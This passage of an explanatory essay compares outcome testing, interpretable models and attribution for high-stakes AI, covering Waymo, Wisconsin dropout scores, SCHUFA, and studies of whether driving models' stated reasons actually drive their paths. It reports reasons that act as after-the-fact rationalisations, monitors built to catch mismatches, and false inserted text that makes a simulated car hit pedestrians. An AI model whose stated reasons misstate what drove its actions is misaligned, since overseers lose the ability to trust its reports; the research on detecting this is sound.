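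Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools help developers debug models. They criticize explanations meant to win the trust of end users, and they exclude interpretable models from that criticism. In a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi similarly recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. The dispute is therefore mostly about explanations given to doctors, patients and applicants rather than to developers.

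### How much testing is enough

Outcome testing needs enough outcomes, and the worst ones are rare. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the $p$ for which that probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

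A hospital that uses a model on 300 patients without a serious error can conclude only that the rate of serious errors is probably below 1%.

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is treated as a trial, a fleet would have to drive $3 / 0.0000000109$, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

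Measuring the death rate takes far longer than setting a ceiling on it. The margin of error on a count of $k$ deaths is about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ of the count, so an estimate within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

Researchers can get an answer sooner by counting less severe crashes, which are more common. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), a team of mostly Waymo employees compared 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver, up to January 2025, with benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or led to a suspected serious injury. The largest difference was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to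 99%).

These large differences are good evidence that the cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have, but they can't show whether the cars also caused fewer deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths on average over that distance, and would have a 54% chance of causing none.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Waymo's study period ended about seven months before the company released the software that caused its cars to drive around stopped school buses, so the study did not test that release. Crash statistics would have been slow to reveal the fault, since Waymo reported no collisions from it. A media report from Atlanta and the Austin school district's own records revealed the illegal passes. Outcome testing can catch such a fault if someone has chosen to count traffic violations as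 well as crashes.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Outcome testing can also reveal problems that explaining a score would not. Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system used more than 40 features, including test scores, family income, race and school size, to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It labelled the pupil's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high, and the department recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first.

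*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of data. The system sorted pupils well. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

But the labels were meant to get help to pupils who would otherwise drop out. Comparing the graduation rates of pupils with and without the high-risk label cannot measure this effect, because high-risk pupils would graduate less often even if the help worked. Perdomo and colleagues instead used the system's cutoff for assigning the label. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each pupil's predicted chance of graduating and gave the high-risk label if the result was below 0.785, so the cutoff was a prediction of about 0.755. Pupils with predictions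 of 0.754 and 0.756 are practically alike, but only the first group got the label. If the label led to useful help, graduation rates should be higher just below the cutoff than just above it.

Researchers estimated that labelling a pupil high risk rather than moderate risk raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Labelling a pupil moderate rather than low risk raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An effect of 5 points would be valuable, since it is roughly the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The researchers had records for about 215,000 pupils, but only 1,888 were close enough to the high-risk threshold to count in the 4.8-point estimate.

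A school counsellor might learn from a correct attribution that a pupil's score was due mainly to poor test results, but she would not learn whether the label had ever helped anyone.

Comparing scores with outcomes also exposed a bias in the ranking. White pupils with predictions of about 0.35 graduated at the same rate, 80%, as non-White pupils with predictions of about 0.6. A school that helped pupils with the lowest predictions first would therefore reach White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally at risk. The attributions for individual pupils could all be accurate without revealing this bias.

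Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. In Wisconsin, where school districts are highly segregated by income and race, they found that they could use data about schools and districts alone to choose a group of pupils for whom help would do as much good as for those chosen by individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Attribution cannot show this, because it describes how the current model uses its features, not how well a different model would do without them. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting whole schools was also a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". His team warned against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

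### What results leave unanswered

The Wisconsin evaluation did not establish why the labels had so little measurable effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the department gave schools no set guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. The help may have been too weak, or pupils with moderate-risk labels may have received much of the same help. Anyone who wants to improve the programme has to find out which, and attribution would not answer that either, because the question is what schools did after they saw the score.

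Other faults do come from the model's inputs, and for these the defenders of attribution have their best reply. Outcome tests measure how a model performs across many cases, but a doctor or a loan applicant needs to know about a single one. If a diagnostic system is right on 85 scans out of 100, the doctor knows how often it fails but not whether the scan in front of her is one of the 15. Similarly, knowing that a lender's model predicts defaults accurately on average doesn't help an applicant whose credit file contains an error.

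The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. Aspirin is chemically the same in every hospital, even though patients respond to it differently. The accuracy of Epic's sepsis model varied widely between hospitals, possibly because its inputs depend on local practice. A hospital that knows about this dependence has reason to distrust results from elsewhere, even before it has data from its own patients.

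A supporter of outcome testing can answer that each hospital should run its own trial, and this is right, because no explanation can establish that a model improves patients' health. If doctors get better results from a slightly less accurate model because they understand its output, a trial would capture that too. But if the model fails the trial, the developer still has to work out what to change.

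### Replacing the opaque model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, agrees that explanations of opaque models are unreliable. But in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that developers should build models that people can read from the start, so that the calculation is itself the explanation.

Much of her criticism concerns explanations that approximate the model with a simpler one. If the simpler model agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and people who receive an explanation cannot tell whether their case is one of them. Even if the two models always agreed, the explanation could be wrong. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because these features correlate with race in the data, a simpler model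 could reproduce the predictions by using race instead. The explanation would then attribute a black defendant's high-risk rating to his race, although the original model never received that information.

Saliency maps have a different weakness. They show which parts of an image the network used, but not how those parts support one label over another. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

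The criticism of approximations applies less to Shapley values. They are calculated by running the original model on altered inputs, so they never attribute a prediction to a feature that the model does not receive. With a fixed reference input and enough computation, they are exact. But they only summarise the model, and two different models can have the same Shapley values for the same applicant. The loan model from earlier predicts a risk of $10 + 12m + 4h + 8mh$, where $m$ stands for missed payments and $h$ for a short history. A second lender uses $10 + 16m + 8h$. For an applicant with both problems, both models predict 34% and attribute 16 points to missed payments and 8 to the short history. If she clears her missed payments, the first model's prediction falls to 14% and the second's to 18%. With a cut-off at 15%, only the first lender would then give her the loan, which she could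 work out from the formulas but not from the attributions.

Rudin does not expect developers to write such formulas by hand. An algorithm can search for a short model by minimising

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}.$$

The size might be the number of rules, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Finding the best model is computationally hard because the number of possible rule lists is enormous, but an algorithm called CORELS did it in under a minute for criminal records from Broward County, Florida. The resulting model has three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone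 else.

On those records, the three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks enter 1% of these incorrectly, the chance of at least one mistake in a person's data is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. A defendant can check three rules against his own record, but he may never discover a typing error in the data behind a secret score.

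COMPAS, like the first version of Epic's sepsis model, is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. According to Rudin, the documentation suggests that people could interpret COMPAS if the company published it. But a company that sells predictions has little commercial reason to publish a model that customers could then run for free. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

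### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A case from American hospitals shows how a readable model can expose a fault. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. A simpler model trained on the same records consisted of rules the researchers could read, one of which was that asthma lowered a patient's risk.

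Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used predictions based on this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that had kept these patients alive. The researchers could not interpret the neural network trained on the same records, and they decided that it was too risky to use.

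Rich Caruana, who had worked on that project, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They used an additive model, in which each feature makes its own separate contribution to the predicted probability of death, $p$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

Each $f_i$ is a curve that a doctor can look at on its own. The curve for age, for example, shows how predicted risk changes with age. The asthma pattern appeared again, but the researchers could see it in the model and remove or correct the asthma term. Their most detailed version also included some pairs of features, each of which a doctor can view as a heat map, and it predicted deaths about as accurately as the best opaque models they tried.

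An accuracy test on past records could not have caught the fault, because asthma patients in those records really did die less often. Defenders of outcome testing can fairly say that the model was correct, and that the mistake was using a prediction about patients under normal care to decide who should get that care. But testing the model in its intended use would have meant sending some asthma patients home, and a doctor who read the model could have pointed out the fault before then.

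The asthma case is weaker evidence for choosing interpretable models over attribution. An accurate attribution for a patient with asthma would also have shown that asthma lowered her predicted risk. The additive model has the practical advantage that a doctor can review every term once, before anyone uses the model, without waiting for a patient with asthma. With either method, the doctor has to know enough medicine to see that the pattern is dangerous.

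### SCHUFA's 12 criteria

Germany's credit scoring is now a large-scale example of the change Rudin wants. SCHUFA, a private company, holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany, and banks, landlords and phone companies consult it. On 17 March 2026 it replaced a score based on about 250 attributes with one based on 12 published criteria, according to a client alert on Mondaq. Court rulings on automated credit scoring had added to the pressure for transparency.

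The new score runs from 0 to 999 points. The most heavily weighted negative factor is a payment disruption, such as a default or insolvency. Other criteria include the number and age of a person's credit accounts and credit cards, recent credit enquiries, and the person's own age. SCHUFA counts all enquiries within 28 days as one, so people no longer lose points for comparing several offers.

| Payment record | Points | Loss compared with a clean record |
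|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 264 | 0 |
| Disruption just resolved | 100 | 164 |
| Resolved one year ago | 135 | 129 |
| Resolved two years ago | 152 | 112 |

SCHUFA calculates no score while a person has an unresolved default. If she has already settled the default on her record, she can see exactly how many points she loses for it, and how many she would gain if the entry turned out to be an error. She could not learn this from an attribution for the earlier loan model, but she can from a points table, because each criterion adds its points regardless of the others. She can also check her data and score in a free online account.

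The bank's decision is separate from the score, since the bank chooses its own cut-off and may use other information. A readable score can also still be low for someone with a good income. Several criteria reward a long financial history in Germany, so a recent immigrant can see why her score is low but can do little except wait. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that models using more kinds of data could widen access to credit for recent immigrants, refugees and others with no credit history, but that such models are usually harder to explain.

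### The cost in accuracy

Lenders could see more defaults with the clearer score if it predicts repayment less accurately than the old score for the same borrowers. SCHUFA described its reform in terms of explainability, transparency, fairness and people's ability to influence their scores, none of which measures predictive accuracy.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for tabular data, such as a spreadsheet, where each column already has a meaning. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data.

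More recent evidence mostly supports her. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven types of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned each model extensively, using 68,500 runs in total, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

Interpretable models may still be less accurate in some applications. Bauer and colleagues expect flexible models to predict better as the number of features grows, and standard benchmark datasets may contain fewer features than a large lender can collect. Even one extra error per hundred decisions means 10,000 more errors in a million applications. Rudin's second, milder proposal would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.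 A regulator could then see how much accuracy the opaque model added, if any, and decide whether that justified using it.

### Why driving is harder

A points table depends on features that mean something individually, such as a missed payment. A high-definition camera frame contains about two million pixels with three colour values each, and none of these six million values means anything alone. If a pedestrian moves slightly to the left, thousands of these values change, but the car should still brake. Neural networks are good at driving tasks largely because they learn which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody has managed to write those combinations down as a short list of rules.

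Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. Her approach is to build networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, so that a person can judge whether the matched parts are really alike. She reports that some forms of interpretability can be built into vision models without losing accuracy. But driving is a much harder task than labelling one photograph, because the system must track many moving objects, predict where they will go and choose a path within a fraction of a second. Rudin writes that she has never come across a high-stakes application that needed a completely opaque model, but driving is not among the fields she lists, which are healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

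A developer could make part of the system readable by using a network to identify objects and explicit rules to decide how the car responds to them. One rule might be that the car never passes a school bus with its stop arm out. Engineers could have read such a rule, and checked that nothing took priority over it, before Waymo released its faulty software in August 2025. But the rule would depend on the network to recognise the stop arm. If the network missed it, the car would drive on, and engineers would still need to find out what in the image had misled the network.

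## The case for letting a system state its own reasons

Some driving systems already output text about what they are responding to. When a car controlled by a VLA brakes, the model may produce a sentence such as "slowing for the pedestrian", which a passenger or crash investigator can read immediately. If such sentences are true, engineers may not need a heat map to find out why the car braked.

A sentence can also express the purpose of an action, which a heat map can't. Waymo's cars drove around stopped school buses because their software prioritized clearing the buses' path. A map that highlighted the bus would have looked much the same whether the car was waiting for it or getting out of its way. A truthful log entry such as "moving forward to unblock the school bus" would have revealed the wrong priority. A model that generates language can also answer follow-up questions, such as why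 the car did not change lanes.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, reviewed 171 papers on reasoning in driving models. In their view, the main advantage of text is that people can inspect it. They can compare it with traffic rules, correct it to produce better training data, or show it to passengers. Its main weakness is that it is only loosely connected to what the car does. A model can describe a scene correctly and still output a poor path, and its text may be a rationalisation of a path that a separate part of the system chose.

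### How text can affect the path

A driving VLA's planned path is a series of points for the car to reach over the next few seconds. The text can affect the path only if it feeds into the part of the model that generates the path.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, compared several designs in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. AutoVLA writes its text and its path as one sequence, so each point on the path can depend on every word before it. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a single sentence, and a separate network then generates the path from the image features and the language model's internal record of that sentence. ORION answers three questions, about the scene, the important objects and the right action, then condenses the images and answers into an internal summary. A planner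 generates the path from that summary.

In OmniDrive, the part that generates the path does not receive the text, so changing the text cannot change the path. The two could still match, because both come from the same images. In the other designs, the path can depend on the text, but the model may have learned to rely on the images and largely ignore the text. Researchers can test this by changing the text, keeping the images the same, and checking whether the path changes.

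### The KAIST experiments

Manalu and colleagues edited the text of AutoVLA, ORION and two Alpamayo models, then had each model generate a new path for the same scene. Some edits deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless characters. Others changed the decision stated in the text. For example, "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" became an instruction to nudge right because of a truck on the left.

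A model might react to any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. The researchers therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own text and subtracted the effect:

$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edit}}, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{own}}).$$

Here $a_{\text{own}}$ is the path generated from the model's own text, $a_{\text{edit}}$ and $a_{\text{para}}$ are the paths generated from the edited text and the paraphrase, and $D$ is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If a false sentence moves the path by 1.0 metre and a paraphrase moves it by 0.4, then $\Delta$ is 0.6 metres.

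To give a sense of scale, the researchers blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. For Alpamayo-1.5, it moved an average of 3.28 metres. The table shows how much more each edit moved the path than a paraphrase did, as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking the cameras. The ORION figures come from a different set of recorded scenes.

| Edit to the text | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 | ORION |
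|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 26% | 7% | 0% | 7% |
| Replaced with filler | 17% | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Decision taken from another scene | 4% | 2% | 14% | 1% |
| Decision negated | 1% | 3% | 18% | 4% |
| Decision rewritten | 10% | 15% | 19% | −1% |

AutoVLA's path changed more when the text was missing than when the text gave the wrong decision. ORION's path barely changed when the decision was rewritten. Only Alpamayo-1.5's path responded consistently to changes in meaning, and the effect was 14% to 19% as large as the camera's.

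Manalu and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is only weakly coupled to their driving. The percentages alone don't establish this for Alpamayo-1.5. Blanking the cameras removes the road, the lane markings and every other vehicle, so one false sentence with a fifth of that effect has a substantial influence. The measure also ignores direction, so a path that moved by half a metre may have moved towards or away from what the false sentence implied.

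The 0% figure for deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text means that removing the model's sentence shifted its path no more than paraphrasing the sentence would. This suggests that a false sentence can pull the path away from what the images support, while the model's own sentence usually adds little to the images.

The researchers also checked whether unedited text matched the path. In scenes where the text specified a move to the left or right, they recorded the side on which the path ended. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes (46%), which is no better than chance. Alpamayo-R1's path did so in 59 of 121. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and in 66 of 74 from the dataset used for the Alpamayo models.

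AutoVLA therefore had the best match between text and path, although changing the meaning of its text had little effect on the path. This is probably because its text and path both follow from the same images and driving instructions. An investigator could use AutoVLA's text to predict which way the car would go, but the match would not show why it went there.

In another experiment, the team took an object that the model's text had given as a reason and erased it from the camera images. Software filled in the background and removed shadows and reflections, and people checked the results. This produced edited scenes for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. The models' new text no longer mentioned the missing object, so their descriptions did depend on the images.

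The paths did not always follow the new descriptions. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The researchers give examples of this problem but do not report how often it occurred.

### Correct answers and correct paths

Follow-up questions are useful only if good answers go with good decisions. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 7,285 questions about recorded driving scenes. Some asked which objects were affecting the car, and others asked what the car would have done if, for example, a green light had been red. For 1,000 of the changed situations, the paper also constructed a suitable path to compare with the model's.

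Ten of the 13 models were built for driving. The best of the 13 answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across models, accuracy on the questions had no statistically detectable relationship with the accuracy of the paths. When a question changed the situation, most models either changed their paths too much or kept them close to the path for the original scene.

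Comparing so few models can't establish whether any one model's path depended on its text. But the comparison is a reason not to accept a car's good answers as evidence that it drives for good reasons.

### Uber's simulator experiments

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from Uber's autonomous-vehicle labs, is more favourable to Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers replaced the text of three models as the models drove in CARLA, a driving simulator. As a check, they put each model's own text back through the same procedure, and its path stayed essentially unchanged.

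On an empty street, giving Alpamayo-1.5 the sentence "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened its planned distance over the next two seconds by an average of 0.39 metres at a single decision. A false sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and a sentence about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 metres. All three changes were in the direction the text called for.

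The researchers then inserted the false sentence about the car at every decision and let the simulation run. After 5.9 seconds, the car was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, a gap of about a third of the route.

False text could also make the car unsafe. When the researchers repeatedly inserted a sentence stating that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The same sentence had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Without the false text, the car stopped every time. The text could therefore outweigh an obstacle less prominent in the image, but not one that filled the lane.

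By contrast, ORION sped up on the empty street when its text described a pedestrian blocking the lane and told the car to stop. Its average speed rose from 6.45 to 8.17 metres per second. Another text, which ORION had written itself, recommended keeping speed but made the car slow down. Shuffling that text's words into nonsense slowed the car almost as much, and replacing them with repetitions of "depicts" nearly doubled the slowdown. ORION's path thus responded to patterns in the text that were unrelated to its meaning.

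Yet ORION's text matched its speed changes better than Alpamayo-1.5's did. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to ORION's text and path each responding separately to the same images. Alpamayo-1.5 matched less well partly because the car slowed early and its text still called for braking after the car had almost stopped.

### Why the two studies disagree

The KAIST and Uber findings agree more than the two studies' conclusions suggest. Both studies found that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the meaning of its text, that Alpamayo-R1 does so less, and that ORION does not. The effects on Alpamayo-1.5's path were also similar in size. Changed decisions moved the path by about half a metre on average in the KAIST study, and false reasons to stop shortened it by just over a third of a metre in Uber's.

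The two studies used different comparisons. Manalu and colleagues used recorded scenes, examined one decision at a time and divided the effect by that of losing all camera input. Nguyen and colleagues let the car continue from wherever each altered decision took it, so small shifts accumulated into a 20-metre gap. A false belief that lasted six seconds could cause such a gap on a real road, but a single false sentence would matter less if the car corrected it a moment later.

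The simulator probably also exaggerated the effect for the Alpamayo models. NVIDIA trained them on real camera images, so the simulator's artificial images differed from their training data. Nguyen and colleagues expect that this made vision less influential and the text more so, and they treat their effect sizes for these models as upper limits. ORION's developers trained it on data from the same simulator, so this problem does not affect its results.

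The poor left-right result is harder to reconcile with Uber's findings. Uber's edits were commands to stop or accelerate, so Alpamayo-1.5's text may influence its speed more than its direction. Alternatively, the KAIST measure may have been inaccurate for some paths on bends.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a scene in which Alpamayo-1.5's text was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". The road curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. Within the lane, the car did move left as stated, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. A measure based only on where the path ended could count this as a contradiction. AutoVLA's typical left and right endpoints were 7 metres apart, compared with 1 centimetre for Alpamayo-1.5. AutoVLA's larger gap would be consistent with its stated directions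 referring mostly to full turns, and if they did, bends in the road would affect its result less.

### Training models to match their words

Supporters of stated reasoning can reply that these are faults of current models, which developers can correct. NVIDIA had already given Alpamayo-1.5 extra training meant to make its text match its path, which may explain why it responded to meaning more than Alpamayo-R1 did.

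In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (July 2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues trained a model called Pinocchio to detect contradictions between the images a driving model receives, its description of the scene, its reason for a manoeuvre, the manoeuvre it chooses and its path. They then trained a driving model with rewards for staying close to a human driver's path and for avoiding contradictions.

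On about 20,000 recorded scenes from Germany, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 61.4% of the driving model's outputs fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for the accuracy of its path. However, the average distance from the human driver's path rose by about 4%, from 4.17 to 4.32. Gemini had also labelled the examples used to train Pinocchio, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates as consistent. In a separate check, though, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the kind of contradiction.

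The researchers hoped that consistent reasoning would help most with rare dangers, so they added fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 images. The model trained for consistency responded properly in both its text and its path in five of the 66 scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.5%) for the model trained only on path accuracy.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not prove the path depends on the text. A model can earn the same reward by using the images to choose a path and then writing a sentence to fit it. AutoVLA and ORION show that text and path can match even when the meaning of the text has little effect. Researchers would have to edit the text again after such training to verify that the path depends on it.

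### Monitoring and binding rules

A developer can also leave the model as it is and check its text while the car drives. Yu and colleagues collected 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's sentences and their accompanying paths from simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Annotators judged 50 of the sentences unreliable, most often because they described something the images did not support. Of the 100 reliable sentences, 26 did not match the path. The researchers deliberately chose varied scenes, so these rates may not hold for ordinary driving.

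A mismatch between the sentence and the path was a useful warning, since seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. The researchers built monitors in which a second AI model compares each sentence with the path and the shape of the lane. The most accurate monitor caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms.

This approach doesn't reduce driving accuracy by itself, because the monitor leaves the path unchanged. Its drawbacks are false alarms and delay. The most accurate version flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones, so a car that braked at every alarm would often brake unnecessarily. Alpamayo-1.5 produces a new plan every tenth of a second, while one of the more accurate monitors took almost four seconds per check. A version that took about a tenth of a second raised 22 false alarms about mismatches.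 All of the versions relied on people to remove unreliable sentences beforehand. Yu and colleagues tested them on recorded outputs, so it is still unknown whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

A stricter solution is to give the text direct control over the path. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model listed facts about the scene, such as a red light or the distance to the vehicle ahead. A fixed rule then removed any path that contradicted these facts, such as one that crossed the stop line at a red light. Whenever the rule changed the path, an engineer could see which stated fact was responsible.

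The text was then faithful by design, but not necessarily correct. On a benchmark of difficult scenes, the simulator confirmed the stated fact for only 40% of the changes. The average score rose from 41.2 to 43.6, but the facts may not have caused the increase. The score was 2.0 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 4.2) than in a comparison that changed the path in the same images without using the facts. In a stronger system that used only the stated free distance ahead, the facts made no clear difference on difficult scenes and lowered the score on ordinary ones by 2.0 points.

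### What still needs a test on the inputs

Stated reasons can replace a heat map when someone needs a quick account as a starting point for investigation. An engineer with thousands of hours of recordings can search the text for "school bus" to find relevant scenes. She can treat each sentence as a hypothesis and look first at the scenes where the text doesn't match the path. Where a fixed rule connects the text to the path, as in the system built by Jain and colleagues, she can also see from the text why the rule changed the path, but she still has to check whether the stated fact was true.

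For an ordinary driving VLA, a sentence about a pedestrian does not establish that the pedestrian made the car brake. To find out, an engineer has to remove the pedestrian from the images and rerun the model. An attribution method repeats this kind of test across the whole image, which matters because the text can omit what changed the car's path. Jain and colleagues cite research in which small image changes altered Alpamayo-R1's path, sometimes causing collisions, while its stated reasons stayed the same.

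The driving studies cannot show how often LLMs that assess loans or use software tools misstate their reasons, but the same kind of test can be used on them. Suppose an LLM makes the same predictions as the earlier loan model, with the cut-off at 20%, and gives the applicant's short credit history as the reason for refusing her. If she waits until her history is long enough, the lender will refuse her again, because her missed payments alone keep her above the cut-off. The lender could have found this out before sending the letter by changing each feature and rerunning the model.

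## Does attribution find faults that testing misses?

Attribution does not require anyone to suspect a particular feature. Its supporters therefore argue that it reveals faults before they harm anyone, while ordinary accuracy tests often do not.

### How ordinary test data hide a shortcut

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect a lung disease from X-rays. One of its scanners prints a small mark on every image, and staff use that scanner mainly for very ill patients. The mark therefore appears on 90% of sick patients' images and 10% of healthy patients' images. The model learns to predict disease whenever the mark is present, regardless of how the lungs look.

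Developers usually test a model on images held back from the same collection, where the mark is as good a clue as it was in training. The table compares that test with tests at two other hospitals. Each test uses images from 1,000 sick and 1,000 healthy patients.

| Hospital | Sick patients with the mark | Healthy patients with the mark | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 900 | 100 | 900 + 900 | 90% |
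| Hospital that uses the scanner equally for both groups | 500 | 500 | 500 + 500 | 50% |
| Hospital with the same habits as the original | 900 | 100 | 900 + 900 | 90% |

If the mark appears on a share $p$ of sick patients' images and a share $q$ of healthy patients' images, the accuracy is $(p + 1 - q)/2$. A test at another hospital therefore exposes the fault only if staff there use the scanner differently.

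A tester who suspected that the model relied on the mark could find the fault using only patients from the original hospital, because the model is wrong about all 100 sick patients without the mark and all 100 healthy patients with it.

An attribution method could reveal the fault to someone who did not suspect the mark, but only on some images. It would assign the whole prediction for a marked image to the corner of the film. If the image and the reference input were both unmarked, it would assign zero to every part of the image, because the model gives the same output for both.

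Attribution might reveal a fault that nobody had thought to test for, detect a fault earlier than a test would, or locate the cause of a failure that a test has already revealed. A test could reveal almost any fault that attribution finds, because someone who knows that the model relies on a shortcut can alter that feature of the input and rerun the model.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

A well-known medical case comes from 2020, when many research teams reported models that detected COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The models seemed accurate in ordinary tests but failed at new hospitals.

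This was likely because researchers had often taken training images of COVID-19 patients from one source and those of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources helped to predict the diagnosis. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that DeGrave and colleagues combined explanation methods with generative adversarial networks to find out what the models used. These networks produce realistic images, which let researchers see how an X-ray would have to change for the model to change its answer.

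Testing at a second site would have been enough to detect this fault. The explanations also showed where it was, which a developer needs to know to repair it. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a model trained on pictures of cows in meadows and camels in deserts. An external test shows that the model fails, but not why. Once the developer learns that the model distinguishes meadows from deserts, she can collect pictures of camels on grass.

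DeGrave and colleagues also argue that external testing cannot ensure that a model relies on signs of disease. They are right in principle, because a model that relies on a hospital's scanning habits could still pass a test at another hospital with the same habits. But the COVID-19 models failed at new hospitals, so they are not an example of a fault that external testing missed.

Researchers can also test the data for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of difference between images, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate COVID-19 patients' images from the others, with an AUROC significantly different from 0.5, a diagnostic model could use the same difference as a shortcut. The networks detected shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast in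 COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

This test can detect a fault earlier than attribution can, because it doesn't need a finished model, but someone has to decide which differences to look for. A heat map might be little help with differences in sharpness, because the whole image is sharp or blurred and no single region stands out.

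### The Sybil audit

Sybil is a neural network that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from one CT scan. Its developers used more than 28,000 scans from a large American screening trial, and researchers have since validated it on patients in several other settings. *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026) examines what the model's predictions depend on.

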